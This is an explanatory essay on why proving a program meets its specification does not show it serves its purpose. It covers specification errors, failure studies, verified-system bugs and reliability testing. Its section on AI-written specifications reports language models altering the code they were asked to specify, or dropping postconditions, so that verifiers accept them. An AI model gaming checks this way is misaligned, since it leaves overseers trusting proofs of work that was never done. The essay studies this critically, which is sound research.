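Smith and Fetzer both concluded that a system with a proved program can still go wrong, which makes their claims easy to confuse. Smith was concerned with the gap between the designers' model and the world, and Fetzer with the gap between a program and the machine that runs it. Smith's paper includes an example of each. The moonrise false alarm came from a flaw in the designers' model. In another American warning system, a faulty chip caused a false alarm by putting random digits into the number of Soviet missiles sighted. The two problems needed different fixes, a better model of the sky for the first and more reliable chips for the second.

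Fetzer's gap concerns the first of the four questions in the previous section, whether the implementation satisfies S, provided that "implementation" means the physical device. Smith's gap concerns the third and fourth, whether E is true and whether R expresses the purpose. The two-world argument depends only on Smith's gap, because the lock can work perfectly in both worlds.

The distinction is older than either paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in 1950 Alan Turing separated "errors of functioning", which come from physical faults, from "errors of conclusion". In the encyclopedia's reading, an error of conclusion can occur when a program meets a specification that does not express what its users need.

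Engineers who verify software still test it. Paulson asked Gerwin Klein what remained to be tested in seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's resources) with a full proof that it functions as specified. Klein listed code that the proof assumes is correct, timing and performance, and how the kernel works with other software. He also included tests of verified code to confirm that its interface to other programs is the one people intended.

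### Putting the world into the proof

An obvious response to the two-world argument is to write R and E in a formal language too. Engineers can then prove that a machine satisfying S will bring about R, so the proof will cover strangers and doors as well as passwords.

Jackson (2006), in *What can we expect from program verification?*, supports formally describing a system's purpose and environment as well as its specification. At a complicated road junction, the purpose is safe and orderly traffic, which concerns drivers and pedestrians. A specification that mentioned only the signals to the lights and from the buttons would be too complex for anyone to understand. Engineers need to know the road layout, the width of the roads and how long people take to cross in order to see why the lights should change when they do. Once these are written down formally, software can check the reasoning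 from the specification and the environment to the purpose, and it may catch mistakes that engineers would miss when checking by hand.

McCarthy's example is a program that tells aircraft when to land. One kind of specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For example, it might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Another kind requires that the aircraft land safely. McCarthy calls the first "illocutionary" and the second "perlocutionary", after the philosophers' distinction between ordering someone to do something and getting them to do it. Whether the program meets the second specification is also a mathematical question if we have a mathematical theory of pilots, radios and aircraft.

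The theory of the world that a proof relies on has to be true. It might state that pilots obey instructions, or that every aircraft nearby is using the system, and the proof takes these statements as premises. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library raises this objection to proposals for proving AI systems safe. The proposals add a formal model of the world, but somebody still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

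The engineers could try to prove E too. Suppose E says that residents keep their passwords private. This follows if the house rules forbid sharing and the residents obey them, but the proof then rests on the new assumption that residents obey. The engineers might derive that assumption from a theory of how residents respond to warnings, and then they would need evidence for the theory. Each step replaces one statement about the world with others, and a deduction about the world always needs at least one premise about the world.

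The exercise is still useful despite the regress, because the new assumption may be easier to check than the old one. A manager can probably find out whether residents obey house rules before anybody installs a lock. The chain of assumptions can stop wherever there is good enough evidence, and gathering that evidence is validation.

Software rests on many layers of other people's work, and each layer has a specification that could be wrong. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay on formal verification, gives the example of a program that tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmer may assume that this returns some harmless value, while the compiler writers may treat it as forbidden and let the compiler do anything in response, including removing safety checks. The programmer and the compiler writers could each have a valid proof based on their own version of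 the rules, and the compiled program could still fail.

If engineers prove all the layers together, such a disagreement makes the proof fail. An error in a middle specification can survive only if it doesn't affect the final theorem. In one project, a single proof covered all the digital parts of a light bulb controlled over the internet. Extending the proof this way means people have to trust only the top and bottom specifications, instead of one at every layer.

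Smith's and Fetzer's gaps lie at the top and bottom specifications. The top one has to match what people want from the light bulb, and the bottom one has to match the physical hardware. The essay acknowledges that getting the top one right remains a challenge.

### When the specification is the agreement

A software supplier might object to judging a program by its purpose, because customers' wishes are often vague and changing, and different people want different things. Smith imagines a chain in which the public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and so on down to a technician who writes a program to tell a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. The supplier might ask whose intention the program should serve, and say it seems fairer to call a program correct if it satisfies the specification the parties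 agreed on.

Dijkstra defended a division of labour in which, as Jackson describes it, the specification is a firewall between Boehm's two questions, so that programmers have to answer only the first. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a description becomes a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, so that any mismatch between them counts as a fault in the artefact.

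This is a sensible way to decide who has to pay for repairs, but it doesn't make the specification identical to the purpose. Smith gives the example of a contract for a refrigerator. The buyer asks for an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a volume of half a cubic metre and a manufacturing cost below $100. A cold plastic bag might meet these terms, and so might a refrigerator that flings objects across the kitchen when opened. The supplier could be entitled to payment even though the buyer would not have a usable refrigerator.

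The buyer could add more terms, but Smith thinks no list could be complete, because people rely on common sense to fill in the rest of a contract. The terms may also exclude good products. If a customer puts a running toaster inside the refrigerator, the temperature will rise above 6 degrees, but nobody would call the refrigerator defective.

I think the decisive reply is in Turner's own account: people revise a specification when they find that it does not capture what clients and users intended.

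 If the specification simply were the purpose, there would be nothing for them to find.

The objection holds where conformity is what somebody wants. A plug manufacturer wants its plugs to fit standard sockets, and matching the standard achieves most of that. Even then, the people who wrote the standard had a purpose for it, such as preventing electric shocks.

### Purposes that are already formal

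The argument is weaker for programs that solve mathematical problems, such as sorting a list or, in Jackson's example, computing the convex hull of a set of points in space, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The relevant facts are axioms and theorems, so R follows from S without any assumptions about residents or trains. If people want exactly a sorted list, and S requires exactly that, the second world does not exist and premise 2 is false. Leaving aside hardware faults, a proof that the program meets S then also shows that it serves its purpose.

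Writing the right specification is harder than it looks. Suppose the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

In a similar example from Smith, a programmer wants to split a number *C* into two factors and specifies that the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. For 14, the programmer expects 2 and 7, but the program returns 1 and 14, even though it has a valid proof of correctness. If the programmer then adds that neither factor may be 1, a new version could return −1 and −14.

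Verification can catch this kind of mistake when the routine is part of a larger program. Suppose a program uses the sorting routine to find the median of some measurements. An engineer could not prove that program correct knowing only that the routine returns a list in ascending order, because an empty list meets that description and has no median. The routine's purpose comes from the larger program and is written down formally, so an engineer can check the routine against it by proof.

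Even when a problem can be specified formally, the specification may not match what the user needs. Jackson points out that someone who asks for the median or the convex hull of a set of points may really need the smallest cube that contains them. Similarly, a library that sorts its readers by surname has to decide whether "de Vries" belongs under D or V, and it can't derive the answer from a theorem about sorting.

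### What people find while writing a specification

The most practical objection is that formal work improves specifications, whatever a finished proof shows. Writing a requirement in a formal language forces engineers to decide what it means, and they often discover that nobody had decided. Smith agrees that many simple bugs come from unclear models and that people find them while attempting a proof, although the proof itself does not identify them.

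A failed proof can also help, because it can lead engineers to discover that the specification is bad. It shows that the program and the specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong, and Smith sees no reason to assume that the specification is right. In practice, engineers usually end up adjusting both. A successful proof leaves open whether the specification is any good.

Mashkoor, Leuschel and Egyed (2021), in *Validation Obligations*, describe building a formal model from a document that set out the principles of a European train control system. This uncovered around 40 issues in the document, and its publishers later issued updated versions. The paper's method adds validation tasks to each stage at which engineers make the model more detailed. Some tasks are automatic checks, while others require a person to judge whether the model behaves as they expected. Animated pictures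 of the model let railway experts understand and correct the issues without reading the formal notation.

This changes the earlier calculation. If writing the formal specification raised its chance of being adequate from 0.90 to 0.95, a perfect proof would raise the chance of success to 0.95. The limit of 0.90 applies to what the proof itself adds, not to everything a project may gain by attempting one.

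Still, conformity to a specification does not prove fitness for purpose. The railway experts could correct the model because they compared it with what they knew about trains. Mashkoor and colleagues treat this as validation, and they say that completing the proofs does not guarantee that engineers have developed the right system. Their study also has no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 40 issues the same experts would have found by reading the original document with equal care, or how many everyone missed.

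## Verified programs and proofs whose specifications were wrong

Several groups of engineers have estimated how often serious failures begin in a requirement or specification rather than in the code. Their estimates range from a minority of cases to most, partly because they define requirements errors differently. Specification errors are easier to identify in formally verified programs, because a sound proof should already have ruled out ordinary coding mistakes.

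### Failures in spacecraft and control systems

Robyn Lutz, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, published the best-known study in 1993. It covered 209 software errors in two space probes, 87 in Voyager and 122 in Galileo. According to *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of the study, these were the errors from late testing that could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

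Lutz traced the Voyager and Galileo software errors back in three steps: the fault in the program, the human mistake behind the fault, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. At the first step, about half the errors (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo) were functions that the software had but performed wrongly. The second step showed that most faults inside the software came from mistakes in recognising or understanding the requirements, although many of the errors had first looked like simple failures to meet the specification. Nearly half of those mistakes involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Faults in the interfaces between the software and the rest of the spacecraft came mostly from poor communication between teams. Programmers often misunderstood how the hardware behaved, so their environment assumptions (E) were false.

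These results combine misreadings of correct requirements, which verification should catch, with missing requirements, which it may not. The sample also contains only errors that survived until late testing. Earlier reviews may have removed many simple coding mistakes, which would make requirements look worse than they were. But the sample also omits errors that nobody noticed before the probes were in use. Lutz and Mikulski later observed in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers of complicated embedded systems keep discovering requirements after deployment.

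The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, looked at failures in use. Its booklet analyses 34 incidents involving control systems, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown:

| Where the primary cause lay | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
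| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The often-quoted 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. The figure is old, because HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from the first edition of 1995. HSE wanted case studies that would raise awareness and show that obvious defects were preventable, so the incidents were not a random sample of failures. Even if they had been, 15 out of 34 would be compatible with a true share from about 30% to 60%.

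Adelard, which led a project to build on HSE's work, describes the chart as sorting incidents by primary cause. Choosing that cause takes judgement. The analysts who traced the Warsaw accident back to 16 starting points would have had trouble assigning it just one.

A longer list by NASA's Lorraine Prokop, *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly, about 90% of them in aerospace. Two NASA teams included every case they could find with credible documentation, so the list favours famous failures over minor ones. They judged that additional code could have prevented 40% of the incidents. They considered only 16% to be traditional programming errors, and they attributed none to a compiler, programming language or operating system.

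Prokop thinks written requirements are rarely detailed enough for it to be fair to treat all missing code as missing requirements. In 2007, F-22 fighters had a software failure when they crossed the international date line. It is easy to say afterwards that there should have been a requirement about the date line, but Prokop wonders whether engineers would have been more likely to find the problem by testing the aircraft as they meant to fly it.

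Two accurate descriptions of the same failure can also put it in different categories. Prokop lists the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 as a programming error, because the software converted a number to a format too small to hold it and had no protection against the overflow. Ladkin calls it a requirements error, because the program was written for an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, and the requirements for Ariane 5 did not mention the limit on that number, although the new rocket's flight would exceed it.

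People may be too quick to blame the code when a failure is first reported. In 2018 the UK's Health Secretary said an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had not received invitations to breast cancer screening, and blamed a "computer algorithm failure". According to Bernardi and colleagues, the final report on the incident found that the national service specification and the IT system had expressed age differently.

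Two NASA sources seem to disagree about how many software problems come from coding. In an article from NASA (2013), engineers examined 130 root causes of software problems and traced most of them to a poor understanding of requirements and design, particularly at interfaces. Slides from NASA (2016) report that coding, interface and integration faults were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. Different samples may explain some of the disagreement. Lutz found that safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while other errors more often originated in design. A count that includes minor faults could therefore give requirements a smaller share than a count of dangerous ones. I trust the general finding, that bad requirements cause many serious failures, much more than any of the percentages.

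### Bugs in formally verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three coordinate several computers over a network, where rare combinations of delays and crashes make ordinary testing difficult. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

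Eleven of the bugs were in unverified code that connected the verified program to the operating system and the network. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. In an unverified system, one would expect many of the worst bugs to be in the protocols.

The proofs seem to have worked as intended. Most of the problems arose where the verified code met the rest of the system. For instance, a proof may assume that a message arrives exactly as another computer sent it. If the connecting code cuts long messages short, the assumption is false, and the theorem no longer applies to the running system.

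Whether those eleven bugs count as failures of verification or of validation depends on what counts as the machine. If the machine is only the verified program, the connecting code belongs to its environment, and the proof relied on a false E. If the machine is all the software on the computer, the implementation did not satisfy its specification, and a larger proof could have exposed the problem. Only the three specification bugs are clear cases of a program conforming to the wrong description. Three out of 16 is a smaller share than in the HSE's incidents. However, these were research projects with fairly technical purposes, and searching code for bugs is unlikely to reveal that customers wanted something else.

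The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel whose functions have been fully verified, publish a list of what the proof assumes. The hardware must work as described, and the kernel must manage the processor's caches properly. The code that starts the kernel must be correct, as must some assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

Many devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty one could overwrite the kernel's data and make the kernel misbehave even if every line of its code were correct. The developers therefore also assume that this access is switched off or that the devices using it are trustworthy.

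Later work has shortened the list of assumptions behind seL4's proof. The original 2009 proof covered the kernel's C code and assumed that the compiler was correct. A later proof removed that assumption on some processors by extending the result to the compiled program. The developers have also proved that the kernel's specification enforces certain security properties, such as preventing one program from altering another's data without permission. This addresses a different risk, that the kernel perfectly implements an insecure specification. An engineer who uses seL4 still has to check whether the assumptions remaining on the list hold for a particular computer.

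### A correct proof of an easier problem

Mathematicians can have the same trouble. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, on Erdős problem 124. Aristotle produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof was correct, but the statement it proved was easier than the problem that Paul Erdős and three colleagues had published in 1996.

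The problem is about sums of powers. Take the numbers 3, 4 and 7 and list the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Can you make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from the lists of powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each entry at most once? The general problem covers any set of starting numbers *d* whose fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does here. The 1996 version also covers lists that leave out the smallest powers, including the 1s, provided the starting numbers have no common factor.

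If the lists include the 1s, the proof is short. In increasing order, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16 and so on. The condition on the fractions guarantees that each entry is at most one more than the sum of all those before it. The three 1s make every number from 0 to 3. Adding the next entry, 3, extends this to every number up to 6, and adding 4 extends it to 10. Each later entry extends the range in the same way without leaving a gap, so every whole number is such a sum.

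This argument cannot start without the 1s, because no combination of the remaining entries makes 1 or 2. Some later statements of the problem had omitted the restriction on small powers, and the Lean version followed them. The proof and the computer's check of it were both correct. People introduced the mistake when they restated the problem, and finding it required comparing the formal statement with the 1996 paper.

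### Specifications written by AI

Language models now write programs, proofs and specifications. Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) is named for the task of translating what a user informally wants into something a computer can check, such as a few example inputs with their expected outputs or a full logical description for use in a proof. A specification can be useful even if it is incomplete. Lahiri reports that conditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a benchmark drawn from large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed.

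A weak specification is dangerous because it is easy to satisfy. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications of small Java programs, about 95% of them written by language models and the rest by older tools. A verifier had proved that each program satisfied its specification. Of these specifications, 3,395 (22.7%) had no postcondition, the part that states what must be true of the program's result. More than half of those were just the original program with no specification added, which the verifier accepted because there was nothing to violate.

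In another 840 cases (5.6%), the model had changed the code it was supposed to describe, usually the body of the program, so the verifier proved something about a different program.

One specification in the study has a postcondition and is still nearly useless. The program swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's specification requires only that a lower-case letter produce *some* capital letter. A program that turned every lower-case letter into "Q" and returned nonsense for every capital would satisfy it. The specification also excludes inputs such as "+", which the real program handles properly. As in the Erdős case, the proof is valid, but it doesn't establish that the program does what it was meant to do.

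To measure how common this is, Misu and colleagues ran each program on five inputs and recorded the outputs. They then altered the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number. A good specification should accept the real outputs and reject the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications accepted most of the real outputs and rejected most of the altered ones.

That figure is approximate. When two doctoral students in computer science rated 100 of the specifications by hand, the automatic measure matched their judgement for 67. The results also depended heavily on the prompting method. With two methods, about a third of the verified specifications had no postcondition, compared with 2.6% with another. The strongest model tested was probably Claude Sonnet 4.6, and developers have since released better ones.

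Human experts make similar mistakes when they review specifications. Lahiri describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It requires every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbids duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the common elements. Automated checks of the collection it came from found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors.

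The results in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) look worse at first. Yang, Li and colleagues asked six models to specify 164 small programs in Rocq, a language for machine-checked proofs. A specification passed if a model could prove that it accepted all the correct test results (about 756 per program on average) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a pass rate of 28%, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, had 1%.

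But these are not error rates for the specifications. Yang and colleagues also had experts write and review specifications for all 164 programs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove that these specifications accepted the correct results for only 50 programs (30%), compared with 46 for its own specifications. Most of the experts' specifications were presumably correct, so many of the failures must reflect the difficulty of writing the proofs. Yang and colleagues likewise note that a successful proof is good evidence, while a failed one might mean that the specification is wrong or only that the prover could not find a proof.

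Across the study's six models, all 107 specifications that passed the tests with correct results also passed the tests with wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found that the models' main difficulty was writing valid Rocq, and that specifications the computer could read were often precise. One possible reason the Java study found something very different is that its methods kept revising a specification until the verifier accepted it, and deleting a troublesome condition is an easy way to get it accepted. This cannot be the whole explanation, since the prompting method that left out only 2.6% of postconditions also used the verifier's feedback. The test with wrong results was also fairly lenient, because the researchers did not ask for a proof when the model judged that a specification rejected a wrong answer.

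Describing a whole system is harder than describing a short program. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 freely downloadable models on TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft have used to describe systems with many parts running at once. The models were given written comments on 26 systems and prompted in four ways. With the method that gave the most readable output, 26.6% of the specifications had valid syntax. With another method, 8.6% also passed a model checker, which searches the possible states of a small version of the system for violations of stated properties.

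The other three methods scored zero on the model checker, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between file directories and to missing modules, so the zeros show little about the specifications. The 8.6% measures how often specifications passed the model checker. The paper calls this "semantic correctness", but a specification could satisfy the listed properties and still describe the wrong system, for instance by leaving out an action that the real system can take.

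None of these three studies measured whether a specification captured what a user wanted. Misu and colleagues took the existing program's behaviour as correct, Yang and colleagues took the test results as correct, and Bisharat and colleagues relied on properties that somebody had already written. These are reasonable choices for a benchmark, but they avoid a problem that Lahiri illustrates with the request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want to keep one copy of the repeated number, giving 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every copy, giving 1, 3, 4. A model could write a complete specification for either reading, and a verifier could prove that a program satisfied it. Lahiri concludes that only the user can decide which specification is correct.

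## Why validation has no formal end point

A proof that a program satisfies its specification is finished once a proof checker accepts the last step, but validation has no last step. Even after a user has explained what "remove duplicates" was supposed to mean, engineers can always ask more about who will use the program and what for. There are four separate reasons for this, and engineers can do more about some than others.

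### The environment is open

Manufacturers build computers so that the programming manual describes them reliably. Jackson observes that when the manual states that an instruction copies a value from one register to another, there is no doubt about what the terms mean or whether the statement is true. Descriptions of the rest of the world are less reliable. A keyboard's circuits determine whether somebody hit a key, but people may be unsure whether one car "hit" another in a traffic incident. Jackson also warns that a general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions, because any number of considerations may bear on it. For example, residents who normally keep their passwords private may still tell a paramedic.

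Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, made a related argument about computer models of nature, such as those that predict how radioactive waste would spread from a repository. They said nobody can verify such a model, meaning show that it is true, because nature is an open system and things outside the model can affect the result. Their everyday example is an author who sincerely plans to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the author goes out because of a death in the family, which the plan did not account for.

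Suppose a visitor finds the author at home, revising. The author may have decided to work despite the sunshine, so the visitor can't conclude that it is raining. Doing so would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, which is reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Engineers commit it if they argue that the environment assumptions (E) must be true because E and the specification (S) together entail the requirement (R), and R came true in a trial.

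Oreskes and colleagues add that two errors can cancel each other out. Suppose the gate at the level crossing takes 12 seconds to come down instead of the assumed 10, and the installers put the train sensor 250 metres away instead of 200. A train travelling at 20 metres per second reaches the crossing 12.5 seconds after passing the sensor, just after the gate has come down, so every trial succeeds. If a maintenance crew later moves the sensor to the intended 200 metres, trains will arrive while the gate is still moving.

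For Oreskes and colleagues, observations can still *confirm* a model. They make it more probable, especially if they are many and varied, but confirmation is always a matter of degree. Rykiel (1996) describes ecological modellers as split between those who consider validation essential and those who, like Oreskes and colleagues, consider it impossible. Much of this dispute seems to be about what "validation" means. Nobody can validate a model in the sense of proving that it represents reality accurately, but Oreskes and colleagues accept validation in the sense of gathering evidence, which they call confirmation.

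They also give a more important, practical warning that a model can fit past data well and still fail when conditions change. They cite a review of five hydrological studies that compared models with later events. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, typically because the modellers had misunderstood the system or had not foreseen a change in it. Five cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that such failures happen. As with the omissions in Smith's models, though, the possible exceptions may all be rare or harmless.

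### Purposes are unstated, disputed and changing

Engineers write down what software is for as far as they can, but Ladkin, in *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, thinks that the idea of what it is "intended to do" is informal and must partly remain so. Some purposes seem too obvious to mention. The care home's owners might never say that residents must be able to get out in a fire, though better interviews could uncover this. Other purposes do not exist yet when the engineers ask, so better interviews would probably not uncover them. Easterbrook notes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of new things for it to do, and that most people did not know they needed a phone with a camera until they saw one.

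People can also agree on all the facts but disagree about the purpose. Self-driving cars are meant to be safe, which might mean reducing total deaths. Koopman (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, that safety involves much more than the overall rate. One of his examples is the transfer of risk. Suppose a new car saved many passengers but killed a smaller number of additional pedestrians. More test driving would measure both effects more precisely but would not settle whether the exchange was acceptable.

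Even a clear purpose can change while engineers are testing for it. If a self-driving car has to be safer than a human driver, the standard rises as human driving becomes safer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, says that deaths on American roads fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A self-driving car with the 1994 death rate would have been almost 60% more deadly than human drivers were in 2013.

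Easterbrook describes two extreme reactions to such changes. Some developers freeze the requirements early, which keeps the project under control, but the product may be useless by the time they deliver it. Others give up writing requirements down, which lets them respond to new ideas, but they may never arrive at a useful product. He advises developers to expect change and update the description of the problem periodically.

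This second reason is weaker than it may look. A changing purpose does not stop engineers from validating a system for its current users, but it does make the result go out of date, quickly for a phone and slowly for a lift.

### Nobody can list what they have not thought of

Engineers can check every assumption on a list and add any they notice are missing, but they cannot tell from the list whether it is complete. In the case of reverse thrust and wheel pulses, Easterbrook says that even designers who corrected their mistake about the wheels could never be absolutely sure that no other circumstance would prove them wrong.

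Some techniques for handling uncertain assumptions can help only if somebody has written the assumption down. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes one in which engineers estimate the probability that an assumption holds and pessimistically count the system as failing whenever the assumption is false.

However, people can sometimes estimate how often surprises happen without knowing what they will be. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* previous projects. If an observer began with no idea of the method's success rate and the projects are independent, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% covers every cause of failure, including those nobody has imagined.

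The new project has to resemble the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building an electronic flight control system. The most novel systems are the most likely to surprise their designers, and they also have the fewest relevant predecessors.

### How long a failure-free test must last

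The fourth reason is that showing failures are very rare takes a very long time. This would be true even if engineers knew the environment perfectly and everyone agreed on the purpose.

Suppose a system fails each test with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p* needs enough tests that a system with failure probability *p* would be unlikely to pass them all:

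(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − *C*). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence, ln(1 − *C*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. The tester therefore needs about 3/*p* tests without a single failure. To apply this to continuous operation, we can count each hour or mile as one test:

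| Claim, at 95% confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |

The figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour comes from civil aviation, where it is the most commonly quoted limit for catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini do not consider it excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in 30 years. But 3 billion hours of testing would take one copy of the system about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years.

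*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli also from 1993, gives a still larger number because it applies the limit of 10⁻⁹ to a whole 10-hour flight. A system that just met this standard would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure.

The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and testers could try an input every tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. They do not think this helps with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second.

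The other rows of the table come from Kalra and Paddock, who used human drivers as the benchmark. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. That is an optimistic minimum, because good cars would often fail the test. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, with a 5% chance of passing the test by causing none. Cars twice as safe would cause 1.5 deaths on average and have only about a 22% chance of passing. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that cars 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer.

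Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reply in the same discussion as Koopman's, questions the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, at the same speed, they would cover 275 million miles in a little over five months. This is a fair objection to quoting the result in years. But a company with 100,000 cars on public roads has already launched its product, and Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what it could show before launch.

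Repairing faults as they appear also does not help much, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and the test had run for 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but the test had run for 71 times that long. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and showing that it has not takes more testing.

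### What the formula takes for granted

The result of such a test applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. Suppose a million people had used the password lock in offices and no stranger had got in. By the formula, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about three entries in a million would let in a stranger, but only in offices like those. Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability depends on the environment as well as the program, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

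The system also has to stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that testing must use the same version of the software as the claim it supports. Koopman notes that every software update, perhaps as often as weekly, and every change in conditions on the road could invalidate earlier experience. In a message that Jones quotes, Strigini accepts that the assumption that nothing changes is normally wrong, but defends the calculation as a check on optimism. A company that hasn't driven far enough to support its claim under that assumption certainly hasn't driven far enough in reality.

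Finally, somebody or something must recognise a failure. Engineers call whatever decides whether a result is correct a *test oracle*. A death on the road is easy to recognise, although Jones notes that when two cars collide, the human driver may have been at fault. A failure of the door lock is harder to recognise. An oracle that compares the lock's behaviour with its specification will record a success every time a stranger enters with a resident's password. Three billion hours of such tests would be excellent evidence that the lock conforms to S, but no evidence that the residents keep their passwords private.

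If an oracle cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, extra tests provide no information about it. An oracle that detects only half of all failures is less of a problem, because the tester can double the upper bound on the failure rate to compensate.

Computers have made this problem relatively more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini look back at their earlier paper and say that engineers can now simulate very long tests cheaply. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle are completely trustworthy.

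### Restricting the conditions of use

One response is to claim that the system works in fewer settings. Easterbrook points out that designers sometimes rely on an assumption they know can be false, and so deliberately restrict where people should use the system. The lock's manufacturer could sell it only for offices. The engineers would then have far fewer circumstances to consider, but they would be assuming that nobody installs it in a care home.

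Designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that never allowed engineers to assume safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which may be feasible. Separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini reported that the proposed design for a new British reactor required its protection system to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

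### Counting what engineers already know

The formula for test length includes only evidence from the tests. Strigini considers this unrealistic for cars, since anyone developing a car would take many precautions that justify some confidence in it before it reaches the road.

A Bayesian calculation can include the confidence engineers had in the system before the test. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how this approach differs from the classical one. Classical 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, there would have been at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures, which is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, engineers need a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test.

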